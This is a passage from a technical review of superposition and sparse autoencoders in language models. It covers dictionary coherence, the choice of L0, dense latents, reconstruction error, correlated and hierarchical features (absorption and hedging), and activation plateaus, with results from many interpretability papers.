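| Science | Gemma 2 9B | 46.8% | 20.4% | 19.3% | 20.2% |
| Science | Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 48.2% | 43.6% | 42.2% |

Text for strongly overlapping latents did better than random text in all nine comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. But the advantage was at most six percentage points, and for numbers, text for weakly overlapping latents did slightly better in two of the three models. Several other types of target showed no clear transfer. The effect was unreliable even in the small models where the researchers had found the overlaps. In GPT-2 Small, text for strongly overlapping latents raised numbers into the top 30 less often than random text did (30.3 percent against 34.7 percent). The shared pairs are good evidence that SAE dictionaries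 overlap in non-random ways, but the evidence that larger models share the same overlaps is weaker.

### The largest overlaps

Most of these studies report averages or selected pairs, but worst-case guarantees depend on the coherence. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, considered the coherence of whole SAE dictionaries. They compared it with a limit derived from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result about fitting many points into few dimensions. For N latents in m dimensions, the limit is

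√(20 ln N / m).

The largest overlap between two directions in an existing SAE's dictionary reportedly often exceeds the limit. For GPT-2 Small, with 768 dimensions and 16 times as many latents, the limit is 0.50. The largest overlap in a random dictionary of that size would be only about 0.2, so a dictionary above the limit contains at least one pair of directions much closer than chance would produce.

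Lee, Davies and colleagues conclude that such dictionaries are unreliable, because the true features should stay within the limit. But the lemma proves only that an arrangement within the limit exists, not that a trained network uses it. Splitting a single feature into two near-copies is also enough to bring a dictionary's coherence close to 1. High coherence may therefore come from either the network or the SAE.

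The worst-case condition cannot be met when the number of features is large. In the example layer, with 50 of its million features active, Welch's bound rules out a coherence low enough to guarantee correct readings. Accurate reading therefore depends on which features are active together, which an average over all pairs does not measure. Suppose ten of the 50 active features are related to the one being read and each has an overlap of 0.2 with it. Together they add 2 to its reading, about 18 times the typical interference from 50 random directions. But these ten overlaps would raise that feature's mean squared overlap with all the other features by less than 0.2 percent.

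A direct test would use real inputs and add up the overlaps between each feature's readout vector and the directions of the other active features, weighted by those features' values. None of these studies did this. Kozlowski and Boutyline's experiment comes closest, because it measured how a change along one direction affected the model's answers about another property, but it covered only 32 axes and changed them one at a time.

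## How sparse are features in trained models?

Interference depends on which features are active together, and therefore on how many are active at all. People describe features as "sparse" in three different senses:

- Each feature is rare, meaning it is nonzero on a small share of inputs.
- Few features are active at once, meaning k is small compared with the number of dimensions m.
- A feature's values have heavy tails, meaning most are close to zero and a few are very large. The usual measure is kurtosis, which for a value with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of its fourth power.

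A layer can be sparse in one sense and not in another. In the earlier example with 1,000 active features out of a million, every feature is rare, but too many are active at once for 4,096 dimensions. A feature with a Laplace distribution is almost never exactly zero, yet it has heavy tails, with a kurtosis of 6, twice that of a normal distribution. The recovery theorems require few active features, but whether a network gains anything by letting features share dimensions can depend on how heavy the tails are.

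### When sharing dimensions pays

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, derived an exact condition for a small network with quadratic neurons. The feature values f_i are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The network has to compute Σ_i v_i f_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i, but it must first compress the features to h = Wf, with fewer dimensions than features. Its output is ‖h‖² + b. With the best bias b, the average squared error is

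L = (κ − 1) Σ_i (‖w_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} ⟨w_i, w_j⟩²,

where κ is the kurtosis of the features. The first sum is the cost of giving features the wrong weight. The second is the cost of interference, because overlapping directions add products f_i f_j that the correct answer doesn't contain. Higher kurtosis makes it more costly to leave a feature out, while the cost of interference stays the same.

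Suppose a network has one dimension for two equally important features, with v_i = 1. Storing only one feature gives a loss of κ − 1. If both are stored at equal length, the best squared length is (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), and the loss is 4(κ − 1)/(κ + 1). Sharing therefore gives the lower loss exactly when κ is above 3. Scherlis and colleagues found the same threshold for any number of features. When the kurtosis is 3 or less, giving the m most important features a dimension each and ignoring the rest achieves the lowest possible loss.

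Making a feature rarer raises its kurtosis, which equals the kurtosis of its nonzero values divided by p, the probability that the feature is nonzero. If the nonzero values are spread evenly around zero, their kurtosis is 1.8, so the feature passes the threshold of 3 once it is active on fewer than 60 percent of inputs. Sharing can therefore be useful long before features are rare. Greater sparsity then allows features of more unequal importance to share, up to a ratio of (κ − 1)/2. For such features active on 1 percent of inputs, that ratio is about 90.

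The threshold of 3 is specific to the quadratic model, but Scherlis and colleagues saw a similar pattern in experiments with ReLU neurons. Elhage and colleagues also found that features shared neurons more as sparsity rose, in a network with ten features and five neurons. When each feature was active on 5 to 8 percent of inputs, the network represented eight of them, and every neuron was polysemantic. At 4 percent or less, it represented all ten, each with a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

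### L0 is a choice

For trained models, researchers usually estimate k by an SAE's L0, its average number of active latents. Published values vary widely. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) used two open collections of SAEs, Llama Scope and Gemma Scope. The Llama Scope SAEs, trained on Llama 3.1 8B, all have an L0 of 50. Gemma Scope has SAEs with different L0s for some layers, and many of the paper's experiments used SAEs with an L0 of about 60. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports SAEs with an L0 between 977 and 1,987.

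These values differ by a factor of 40 mainly because researchers choose them. Even with one training configuration, the L0 values in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* ranged from about 1,440 to 1,990, depending on how much training data the SAE received and how the researchers selected it.

The average firing frequency of the latents also depends on these choices, because it equals L0 divided by the number of latents. For the same language model and an L0 of 60, a latent fires on average on one token in 273 if the dictionary has 16,384 latents, and on one in 2,185 if it has 131,072.

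Researchers have less direct control over the spread around this average, but it also depends on training. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) counts latents that fire on fewer than one token in 100,000. As the researchers reduced the number of active latents after training, the count of these rarely firing latents grew faster in an ordinary BatchTopK SAE than in one trained to work at many sparsity levels.

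### The effect of a wrong L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features. They tested this with 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, whose activations were randomly correlated, with an average of 11 active at once. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but with an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features. Each latent contained positive components of features that tended to occur with its own feature and negative components of features that tended not to.

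Training favours latents that mix features, as a simple case shows. Suppose feature 1 is active alone on 40 percent of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40 percent, and active features always have value 1. The SAE has two latents but can activate only one at a time. If each latent matches one feature, the SAE misses a feature whenever both are active, so its average squared error is 0.4. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that tilting the first latent towards feature 2 can reduce the error to 0.15. With one latent for feature 1 and another for the sum of the two features, the error would be zero.

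Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at the same L0, but the wrong dictionary can have the lower error. In the example with 50 features, the SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88.

To estimate the right L0 for a language model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the average absolute cosine similarity between dictionary vectors. Latents that contain parts of the same feature have more similar vectors, so the similarity should be lowest when the latents mix features least. In the example with 50 features, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and SAEs with an L0 near 200 were also best at identifying labelled concepts from a few latents. For layer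 12 of the Gemma model, they estimated the right L0 at about 200 to 250. Most of the open SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100, which they consider too low.

The evidence that very low L0 values cause mixing is stronger than the evidence for an L0 of 200. In layer 5 of Gemma, similarity between latents hardly changed over a wide range of L0 above 200, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say their method is better at ruling out values than at finding an exact optimum. In layer 12, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others. Their mathematical argument for the method also assumes that the true features are orthogonal. If related features do overlap, as Kozlowski and Boutyline's property axes did, latents should be somewhat similar, and the L0 with the lowest similarity may not be the best.

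Even a correct L0 can differ from k. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 was about 7.6 instead of 11, because the SAE had no room for the rarer features. If Gemma has more features than the SAE has latents, k could be well above 200. But if several latents duplicate one feature, L0 overstates k.

### Latents that are active on many tokens

Some SAE latents fire on more than 10 percent of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied these dense latents in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, mostly using Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Researchers had been unsure whether dense latents reflect something in the model or are a by-product of training the SAE.

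To find out, they took an SAE trained on layer 25, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents, dense latents appeared as before. Longer training did not reduce their number. Dense latents therefore come from a particular part of the activations, and not simply from a tendency of SAEs to produce them from any data.

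This control does not show that each dense latent is one feature. Sun and colleagues think some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features, and that others may span the right subspace but point in the wrong directions. Most latents that fire on more than 30 percent of tokens also come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Such a pair can represent a single quantity that can be positive or negative, so two latents that each fire on 40 percent of tokens may together represent one feature that is active on 80 percent.

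Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. The ones they explained fall into several groups:

- Position latents track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text.
- Word-type latents, mostly in early layers, distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in".
- Context latents, in the middle layers, follow whatever the text is currently about. One pair distinguished facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.
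- Confidence latents, near the output, have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Removing one of them changed how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens, and the effect was much smaller when the researchers held the normalisation step fixed.
- Alphabet latents, in the last layer, raise or lower the scores of tokens that begin with a particular letter.
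- One pair reconstructs most of the direction in which the activations vary most.

The context latents also suggest that a direction's meaning may vary between texts. Sun and colleagues steered the model along these directions and asked a language model judge which of the pair's two topics the continuation resembled. The judge was undecided in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the examples of the topics came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts. However, the direction could still have a single, more abstract meaning that people find hard to name.

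Dense features do not have to interfere with sparse ones. At layer 25, the 21 dense alphabet latents make up 20 percent of all the dense latents, so there are about 105 in total. Even if all 105 needed their own dimensions, they would take up less than 5 percent of the model's 2,304. The quadratic model predicts that some of them do get their own dimensions. For example, a position that varies evenly over a range has a kurtosis of 1.8, which is below the threshold for sharing. One could test this by checking whether sparse latents avoid the dense subspace.

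### What sparse autoencoders fail to explain

If activations were exactly sums of a few features, an SAE with enough latents and a large enough L0 should be able to reconstruct them. In practice, a substantial error remains. Gao and colleagues, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4. The error fell as they added latents, but the fit was substantially better when they assumed that it would level off above zero. Relative to the error of always predicting the average activation, their fitted floor is

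exp(−1.32) × L0^(−0.085).

This is about 20 percent for an L0 of 32 and 18 percent for an L0 of 128. The missing part affects predictions. With its activations replaced by the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million latents, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

The floor is an extrapolation and doesn't limit what every SAE could do. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary, with a vector for every direction, could reconstruct every activation with a single latent. They suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise, such as Gaussian noise, whose reconstruction error hardly falls as the dictionary grows. In 4,096 dimensions, the best of 16 million random directions captures about 0.8 percent of a noise vector's squared length, and doubling the number of directions adds only 0.03 percentage points.

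Engels and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes. They assumed that h is a sparse sum of features plus a dense part, which could be noise or features that do not lie along fixed directions. The SAE's error then has three components: features it has no latent for, the dense part, and mistakes the SAE itself introduces. They estimated the size of each.

1. They fitted the linear map that best predicts the error vector from h. Missing features and the dense part should be at least partly predictable in this way. The SAE's own mistakes should be harder to predict, because an SAE is a nonlinear function of h.
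2. They compared SAEs with different numbers of latents but similar L0. The predictable error shrank as the dictionary grew, and they attribute this decrease to features that the larger SAEs had learned.
3. They extrapolated to very large dictionaries. Any predictable error that remains there is their estimate of the dense part, and the unpredictable error is their estimate of the SAE's mistakes.

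The linear map predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the unpredictable part of the error stayed about the same however many latents the SAE had. A new SAE trained on the unpredictable part had a higher reconstruction error than one trained on the predictable part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. This fits the view that the unpredictable part contains fewer unlearned features.

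Engels and colleagues tested the method on artificial activations, made by adding known amounts of noise to an SAE's reconstructions. The estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 for the dense part and 0.90 for the error made by the SAE. But the method failed on sums of random vectors, even without noise. The division is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that real features resemble SAE latents.

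A low L0 could also produce an error that doesn't shrink as the dictionary grows. Suppose 200 features are active and the SAE can use only 60 latents. It must leave out or merge some active features even if its dictionary contains all of them, and which ones it leaves out depends on h in a nonlinear way. The resulting error would look like one introduced by the SAE. Consistent with this, Engels and colleagues found that the unpredictable part shrinks as L0 rises, and the floor that Gao and colleagues fitted also falls. A large residual is therefore compatible with every feature being rare, if more features are active at once than the SAE can use latents to represent.

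Engels and colleagues also found that a linear probe could predict ‖h‖², the squared norm of an activation vector h, almost perfectly on real activations. This result is consistent with sparse features, but it can't distinguish them from a large constant component in the activations. A linear probe can predict ‖h‖² exactly if features are orthogonal and each is either absent or present at a fixed strength. It can also predict ‖h‖² well if all activation vectors are close to a long average vector μ, because ‖μ + δ‖² is approximately ‖μ‖² + 2⟨μ, δ⟩ when the deviation δ is small.

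### Evidence from text

Word frequencies provide evidence about sparsity that does not depend on an SAE. They roughly follow Zipf's law, which says that the frequency of the i-th most common word is proportional to 1/i. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, this gives about 9 percent for the most common word, one in 11,000 for the thousandth and one in 570,000 for the rarest. If a network has a feature for each word, nearly all of them are rare. Even a feature for the most common word, with value 1 or 0, would have a kurtosis of about 9 after subtracting its average, well above the normal distribution's 3.

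However, word frequencies are little help in estimating k, because each position holds only one word, and the number of active features depends on how many other properties the network represents there. For the word "Canada", Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest features for being a country, being in North America, being a noun and starting with C. The topic, the language and the position in the sentence could add more. Some of these properties are common, so a model whose features are mostly rare can still have a few that are active much of the time. The number of properties in such a list is a minimum for k only if the network represents each one separately.

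### How many active features a layer can handle

Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so we can compare the estimates of L0 with the number of active features that the recovery theorems allow at that width. The table assumes random directions for the two typical cases, and features of equal strength that occur independently. The first row uses Ivanitskiy and colleagues' result for equiangular tight frames, and the others use the formulas cited by Li and colleagues, so all the numbers are rough.

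| Largest k with m = 2,304 | n = 32,768 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU readout, every possible input, overlaps at the Welch floor | about 25 | about 24 |
| Common threshold, typical input | about 43 | about 36 |
| Sparse optimisation, typical input | about 230 | about 130 |

If 200 of 32,768 features are active, k is only 0.6 percent of the total, but it is well above the limit for a threshold. Even an L0 of 60 exceeds that limit. With sparse optimisation, 200 active features are just within the limit if there are 32,768 features in total, but beyond it if there are a million. By these estimates, features in trained models are sparse relative to the number of features, but perhaps not sparse enough relative to the number of dimensions for a simple readout to recover them all.

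Several of the table's assumptions may be wrong for Gemma. Dense features with their own dimensions would add to L0 without adding much interference, and correlated features could help reconstruct one another. Unequal strengths would make weak features harder to read.

A later layer may also need only some of the features, and may tolerate occasional errors. But interference makes even a single feature hard to read reliably. With 200 active features, typical interference is about 0.29, so the readout for an absent feature exceeds 0.5 on about 4.5 percent of inputs. If the feature is present on only 0.6 percent of inputs, a detection threshold of 0.5 produces more than seven false detections for every correct one. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would make about three quarters of detections correct, but the readout would miss the feature on more than a third of the inputs where it is present.

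## Do features occur independently of one another?

Features in real text are not independent, meaning that the presence of one can change the probability of others. A passage that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas, and the token "short" always starts with S.

The theory relies on independence partly because independent sparse features are rarely active together. Suppose two features are each active on 1 percent of inputs. If they are independent, both are active on 0.01 × 0.01 of inputs, or one in 10,000. If instead each is active on half the inputs where the other is, both are active on one input in 200. That is 50 times as often, though each feature is as rare as before.

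Whether features occur independently matters when two of them share one dimension. If they have opposite directions and the model uses a ReLU, errors occur only when both are active, so independent features have an R² of 0.99. If the features coincide half the time, R² falls to 0.49. The total squared error is then 0.01, the same as for storing one feature and always outputting 0 for the other, so sharing the dimension this way doesn't reduce the error.

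Giving both features the same direction now works better. If each feature's vector has length 1/√2, both readings equal (f_1 + f_2)/2. This is correct when both features are active or neither is, and off by one half when only one is. Each feature then has an R² of 0.75 without a ReLU. The two R² values add up to 1.5, whereas the total for two uncorrelated features read linearly from one dimension cannot exceed 1.

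Interference also averages out only if the sign of the overlap between two features is unrelated to whether they occur together. Training might violate this condition because positive overlaps between features that occur together can reduce the error, as in the two-feature example.

*Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls such overlap between related features structural interference, to distinguish it from incidental interference. Correlations between features can also determine which ones overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the cosine similarities between class directions in small models trained from different random seeds. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions and uncorrelated inputs, the similarities in one model had a correlation of only 0.17 with those in another. With correlations across all the classes, the similarities in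 the two models had a correlation of 0.80.

### Words that appear in the same passage

To study realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues needed features that were known in advance and taken from real text. They used the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out prepositions and other very common words. Each input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and feature i is 1 if word i appears anywhere in them. They trained the ReLU network of Elhage and colleagues to compress and reconstruct about 1.6 million such inputs, and used a version without the ReLU as a baseline.

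They first tried both networks on artificial data with twelve features arranged in a cycle, like the months. For each input, they chose a point on the cycle and made features near that point more likely to be active. The linear network stored the m directions in which the data varied most, which preserved the cycle. The ReLU network did much the same in fewer than six dimensions. Starting at six dimensions, which is just enough to give each pair of features its own line, it switched to representing features as pairs pointing in opposite directions. With twelve dimensions, the features became orthogonal and the cycle was no longer preserved.

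An idealised version of the cycle shows how overlapping directions can give correct readings. Suppose feature i varies around its average as cos(θ − θ_i), where θ is the chosen point and θ_i is the feature's own position. Place the twelve directions evenly around a circle in two dimensions, each with squared length 1/6. The reading of feature i is then

Σ_j (1/6) cos(θ_i − θ_j) cos(θ − θ_j) = cos(θ − θ_i),

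which is exactly right. The feature's own direction supplies one sixth of the reading, and the other eleven supply the rest. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

Some harmful interference remains because real passages do not fit so neatly into a few dimensions. The ReLU network can suppress much of it with a negative bias and still benefit from the helpful part. For example, if "Christmas" is the only word in the input, the network outputs about 0.2 for it instead of 1. Related words such as "December" and "day" raise the output, and interference improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the validation samples that contained "Christmas". The negative bias prevents a false detection when the related words appear without "Christmas", but it also leaves the output weak when "Christmas" appears in an unusual context.

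To infer rarer words, the network can depend almost entirely on related words in the context. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had R² values above 0.5 on ordinary passages, but near zero when each word appeared alone.

### Clusters and circles

The same process arranges whole groups of words. With 200 dimensions, the word vectors formed clusters for verbs, names, sports and other categories, and the science cluster had separate regions for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters weakened as Prieto and colleagues increased the number of dimensions to 800, but adding weight decay restored them, because it favours the shorter vectors that constructive interference allows.

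Words with an R² below 0.3 also formed clusters. The network had placed them near related words but lacked the capacity to tell them apart, so a word's position in a cluster does not show that the network represents the word accurately.

The circle of months appeared in a network with 1,000 dimensions. A principal component analysis of the data alone also produces a circle. The network reproduces this circle because it stores the main patterns of variation in the data. In wider networks, the months were nearly orthogonal, while the Roman numerals, which are rarer, still formed an ordered curve.

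A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although none of their directions were orthogonal. The months are therefore in linear superposition, meaning that their directions overlap but reading them requires no nonlinear step. In a network with 800 dimensions, and with 0.5 as the threshold for recovery, the 522 most frequent words were also in linear superposition, but 4,073 were in nonlinear superposition. Even 522 may overstate the role of correlations, because a network might give its most frequent words nearly orthogonal directions, and any nonzero overlap meets the definition.

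### From word lists to language models

Prieto and colleagues repeated the main results on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and found that the days of the week formed a circle. They also trained a small transformer to predict, at each position, which words had already appeared in the text. It also developed semantic clusters and a circle of months. These patterns resemble those in language models, where latents that are active together tend to have similar dictionary vectors.

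The mechanism should apply to any layer that has to store correlated features in limited space. How much it matters in a language model is less certain, because the experiments differ from one in several ways:

- The features are words that appear somewhere in a long passage, so many are active at once. With longer passages, the correlations became stronger and a linear probe could reproduce more of the ReLU network's output. The amount of linear superposition therefore depends partly on the chosen passage length.
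- The networks, including the transformer, had to report which words were present. A language model needs to keep only what helps it predict later tokens.
- The same matrix writes and reads the features. A language model can read a feature along a different vector from the one it wrote, which could remove interference that would otherwise help or harm.

Circles can also form when features are not correlated. Networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around like hours on a clock, develop circles although every pair of numbers occurs equally often. They represent sines and cosines because they use them in the calculation. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement matches how often the features occur together. It does for the months in a language model, but the editing experiments on Mistral and Llama show that models can also use the circle in computation, so both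 explanations may be right.

### Features that occur only with another feature

The strictest form of dependence is hierarchy, where a child feature is active only when its parent is. "Starts with S" is a parent of "short", and "dog" is a parent of "labrador".

Hierarchy, where a child feature occurs only when its parent does, doesn't necessarily make features harder for a network to read. Suppose the parent and child have directions of length 1 with a dot product of 0.9, and each feature has a value of 0 or 1. Projecting the activation onto the child's direction gives 0.9 when only the parent is active and 1.9 when both are, so a threshold between these values works well. If the child could also occur alone, the projection would be 1 in that case, barely above the 0.9 produced by the parent alone.

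Sparse autoencoders have more trouble with hierarchy. *A is for Absorption* shows why with two orthogonal feature directions of length 1, w_1 for the parent and w_2 for the child. The SAE has two latents and no biases. For any δ between 0 and 1, let the encoder compute

z_1 = ReLU(⟨w_1 − δw_2, h⟩) and z_2 = ReLU(⟨w_2, h⟩),

and let the dictionary vectors be d_1 = w_1 and d_2 = w_2 + δw_1. At δ = 0, each latent matches one feature. The table shows what happens for other values.

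| Active features | Probability | z_1 | z_2 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | p_0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent only | p_10 | 1 | 0 | w_1 |
| Parent and child | p_11 | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)w_1 + (w_2 + δw_1) = w_1 + w_2 |

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ. The average sum of latent values, which the sparsity penalty multiplies by λ, is

p_10 + (2 − δ)p_11.

This falls as δ rises, so training favours δ = 1. At that point, the first latent does not activate when the child is present, and the child's latent supplies both directions. The paper calls this feature absorption. If the parent is active on 25 percent of inputs and the child on 5 percent, the average falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

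Many SAEs require every dictionary vector to have length 1, and Shi and colleagues point out that this construction does not meet that requirement. Rescaling d_2 to length 1 raises z_2 to √(1 + δ²), but the average still falls, to 0.27. They also note that the argument covers only one family of solutions, so it does not prove that the best dictionary overall absorbs features.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a more general result for an SAE with an ideal encoder and the same kind of penalty. Two latents can remain separate at an optimum only if their activity meets a condition that depends on what each does while the other is off. A "labrador" latent is never active while the "dog" latent is off, which violates the condition unless the two dictionary vectors are identical. Absorption avoids this problem by replacing "dog" and "labrador" with "labrador"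 and "any other dog", which never apply to the same animal. The absence of a complete "dog" latent is therefore not evidence that the network lacks a feature for dogs.

Ordinary correlation is less of a problem. Dorrell's condition allows two highly correlated latents if each is sometimes off while the other is strongly active. But an imperfect hierarchy can also cause problems. In a toy experiment in *A is for Absorption* where the child feature occurred with its parent 95 percent of the time, the parent's latent had a value of 0.67 when both features were active and 1 when the parent was active alone.

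### First letters in Gemma 2 2B

*A is for Absorption* looked for absorption in the language model Gemma 2 2B, using prompts that ask for the first letter of a word. It trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that word, then searched for SAE latents that matched the probes.

In layer 3, one latent seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81. This latent was not active on the token "short", but a latent for variants of that word was. The "short" latent's dictionary vector had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

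The researchers then removed latents one at a time and measured the score of the correct letter relative to the others. Shi and colleagues report that removing the "short" latent lowered this score by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Removing only the part of the "short" latent that did not lie along the probe had no significant effect. So the model used the general "starts with S" direction to spell "short", and the SAE had assigned that direction to the wrong latent.

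They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones and some trained on Llama and Qwen models. They measured its rate as the number of clear cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe classified correctly. Average rates reached about 0.35 and were higher in SAEs with more latents or a lower L0. The measure probably misses many cases, because it requires the main latents to be completely inactive and a single other latent to have by far the largest effect. However, they chose its thresholds by hand and, as Shi and colleagues note, gave no estimate of false positives. The measure also stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has already moved the spelling information to another token.

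### Narrow dictionaries

Absorption occurs when an SAE has a latent for each feature. If it has room for only one of them, correlation causes a different error, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. Suppose the parent is active alone on 30 percent of inputs and with its child on another 10 percent. The SAE has one latent and no biases, and it encodes and decodes with the same unit vector. If that vector is the parent's direction, the SAE misses the child every time, and its average squared error is 0.1. Tilting the vector about 17 degrees towards the child reduces the error to 0.07. The latent then has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the parent and 0.29 with the child.

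A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this tilt, because the child feature never appears without the parent, so the tilt doesn't make the latent activate more often. If the features are merely correlated, a strong enough penalty can prevent it. When two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other. In these toy examples of ordinary correlation, an SAE with a latent for each feature recovered both correctly.

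Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in Gemma 2 2B by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it. If the old latents contained parts of features that the new ones now represented, training should remove those parts from the old dictionary vectors. They measured how far the old vectors moved along the new ones and subtracted how far they moved along random vectors. Hedging was greatest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536. In one example, training a new latent for style sheets in web pages removed a component from an older latent for "rel", the attribute that links a page to its style sheets.

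A wider dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption, so no width avoids both. Matryoshka SAEs address absorption by requiring the first few latents to reconstruct the activations without the others. But these latents then act as a narrow SAE, so they hedge more. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark, which includes correlated and hierarchical features, Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best despite reconstructing the activations relatively poorly. No SAE design recovered all the features, even though the data were constructed as sums of fixed directions.

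### When merging is correct

Shi and colleagues argue that one must say what an SAE is supposed to recover before judging whether a latent that combines two correlated features is a mistake. The merged latent is an error if the aim is to list the properties in the text, but it may be accurate as a description of the network, which may itself have merged the features.

The word-list networks contain examples of such merging. When the network barely reads "Beatles" directly and infers it from related words, a single latent for the whole topic would describe the network better than a separate latent for each name. In Gemma, by contrast, removing the "short" latent's component along the S probe changed the model's spelling, so the model still used a direction that "short" shares with other words beginning with S.

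Activations alone cannot always distinguish two features from one. If two features always occur together with equal values, then f_1w_1 + f_2w_2 is the same as one feature with direction w_1 + w_2, and no analysis of those activations can separate them. Even when one latent is always active whenever another is, their meanings may be unrelated, and *Tree SAE* (2026) gives examples.

A better test uses inputs in which one feature appears without the other, or edits one direction while leaving the other unchanged. If later layers respond to each feature separately, the merged latent is an error of the tool. The choice of text can also change whether one feature appears to be the parent of another. When Dorrell tested an SAE for GPT-2 Small on the kind of web text used to train it, none of 14 million pairs of latents violated the optimality condition. On French Wikipedia, some pairs did. A latent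 that detected occasional French loan words in English was now active everywhere a grammatical latent was.

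## Do networks filter out the interference?

Interference harms a network only if later layers act on it. Superposition theory assumes that they mostly don't, because a nonlinear step in the next layer sets small false readings to zero. If so, overlapping directions do little harm as long as few features are active at once.

### Thresholds and what they cost

In the toy model, a negative bias removes small false readings, but it also lowers every true value and sets the smallest to zero. Rescaling the output only partly corrects this. With a bias of −0.3, for example, dividing the output by 0.7 restores a true value of 1 but turns 0.5 into 0.29. It also increases any interference on a present feature by 43 percent.

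If a feature is only ever 0 or 1, two neurons can avoid this shrinkage. For a reading x, the combination

2 ReLU(x − 1/4) − 2 ReLU(x − 3/4)

is 0 whenever x is below 1/4 and 1 whenever x is above 3/4. It removes small errors from present and absent features alike, but it would also erase differences in intensity.

Both methods need at least one neuron per feature, but a layer with a million features has far fewer neurons than features. The network must therefore filter many features with shared neurons, or filter only those that its next computation needs. Elhage and colleagues found an example of sharing in a small network that outputs the absolute value of each feature. As Shi and colleagues describe it, a feature wrongly raised an unrelated output through one neuron, a second neuron lowered that output below zero on the same inputs, and the output ReLU removed the negative value.

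### Plateaus around real activations

If a language model suppresses small errors, a small change to its activations should barely affect its predictions. A change along a feature's direction should start to affect them at a smaller size than a random change would, because it is concentrated on one feature. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions, so a random change of length 1 typically alters a feature's reading by about 0.04, while a change of the same length along the feature's direction alters it by 1.

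Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, tested both predictions on GPT-2 Small. They changed the activation vector at the last token in an early layer and measured the effect on the model's output. When they started from a real activation, the output hardly changed until they had rotated the vector by about 40 degrees, but it changed almost at once when they started from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations. They called the flat region around a real activation a plateau. The output also began to change sooner when they moved from a real activation towards another real activation than when they moved towards a random vector, which they took as a sign that the model is more sensitive to feature directions.

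The evidence for sensitive directions depends on the baseline. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pointed out that moving from one activation towards another also removes part of the first, which has a large effect of its own. They instead kept the first activation intact and added the difference between two unrelated activations. Differences between real activations then had almost the same average effect as differences between random vectors with matching covariance. The directions of SAE latents had more effect than completely random directions, but whether they had more effect than the covariance-matched random directions depended on the kind of SAE and its L0. Heimersheim has since added a note to the original report that the baseline may largely explain the difference it found.

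The evidence for the plateaus themselves has held up better. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, gave GPT-2 Large mixtures of the activations from two prompts that differed only in their last token. As the mixture shifted from the first prompt to the second, the output for some pairs stayed close to the first prompt's output and then switched abruptly to the second's. The switch became sharper with each further layer. Holding the outputs of the MLP layers constant removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. The plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without layer normalisation. The filtering should happen in the MLP layers according to superposition theory. However, a model that has to select between two continuations might also switch abruptly for reasons unrelated to interference.

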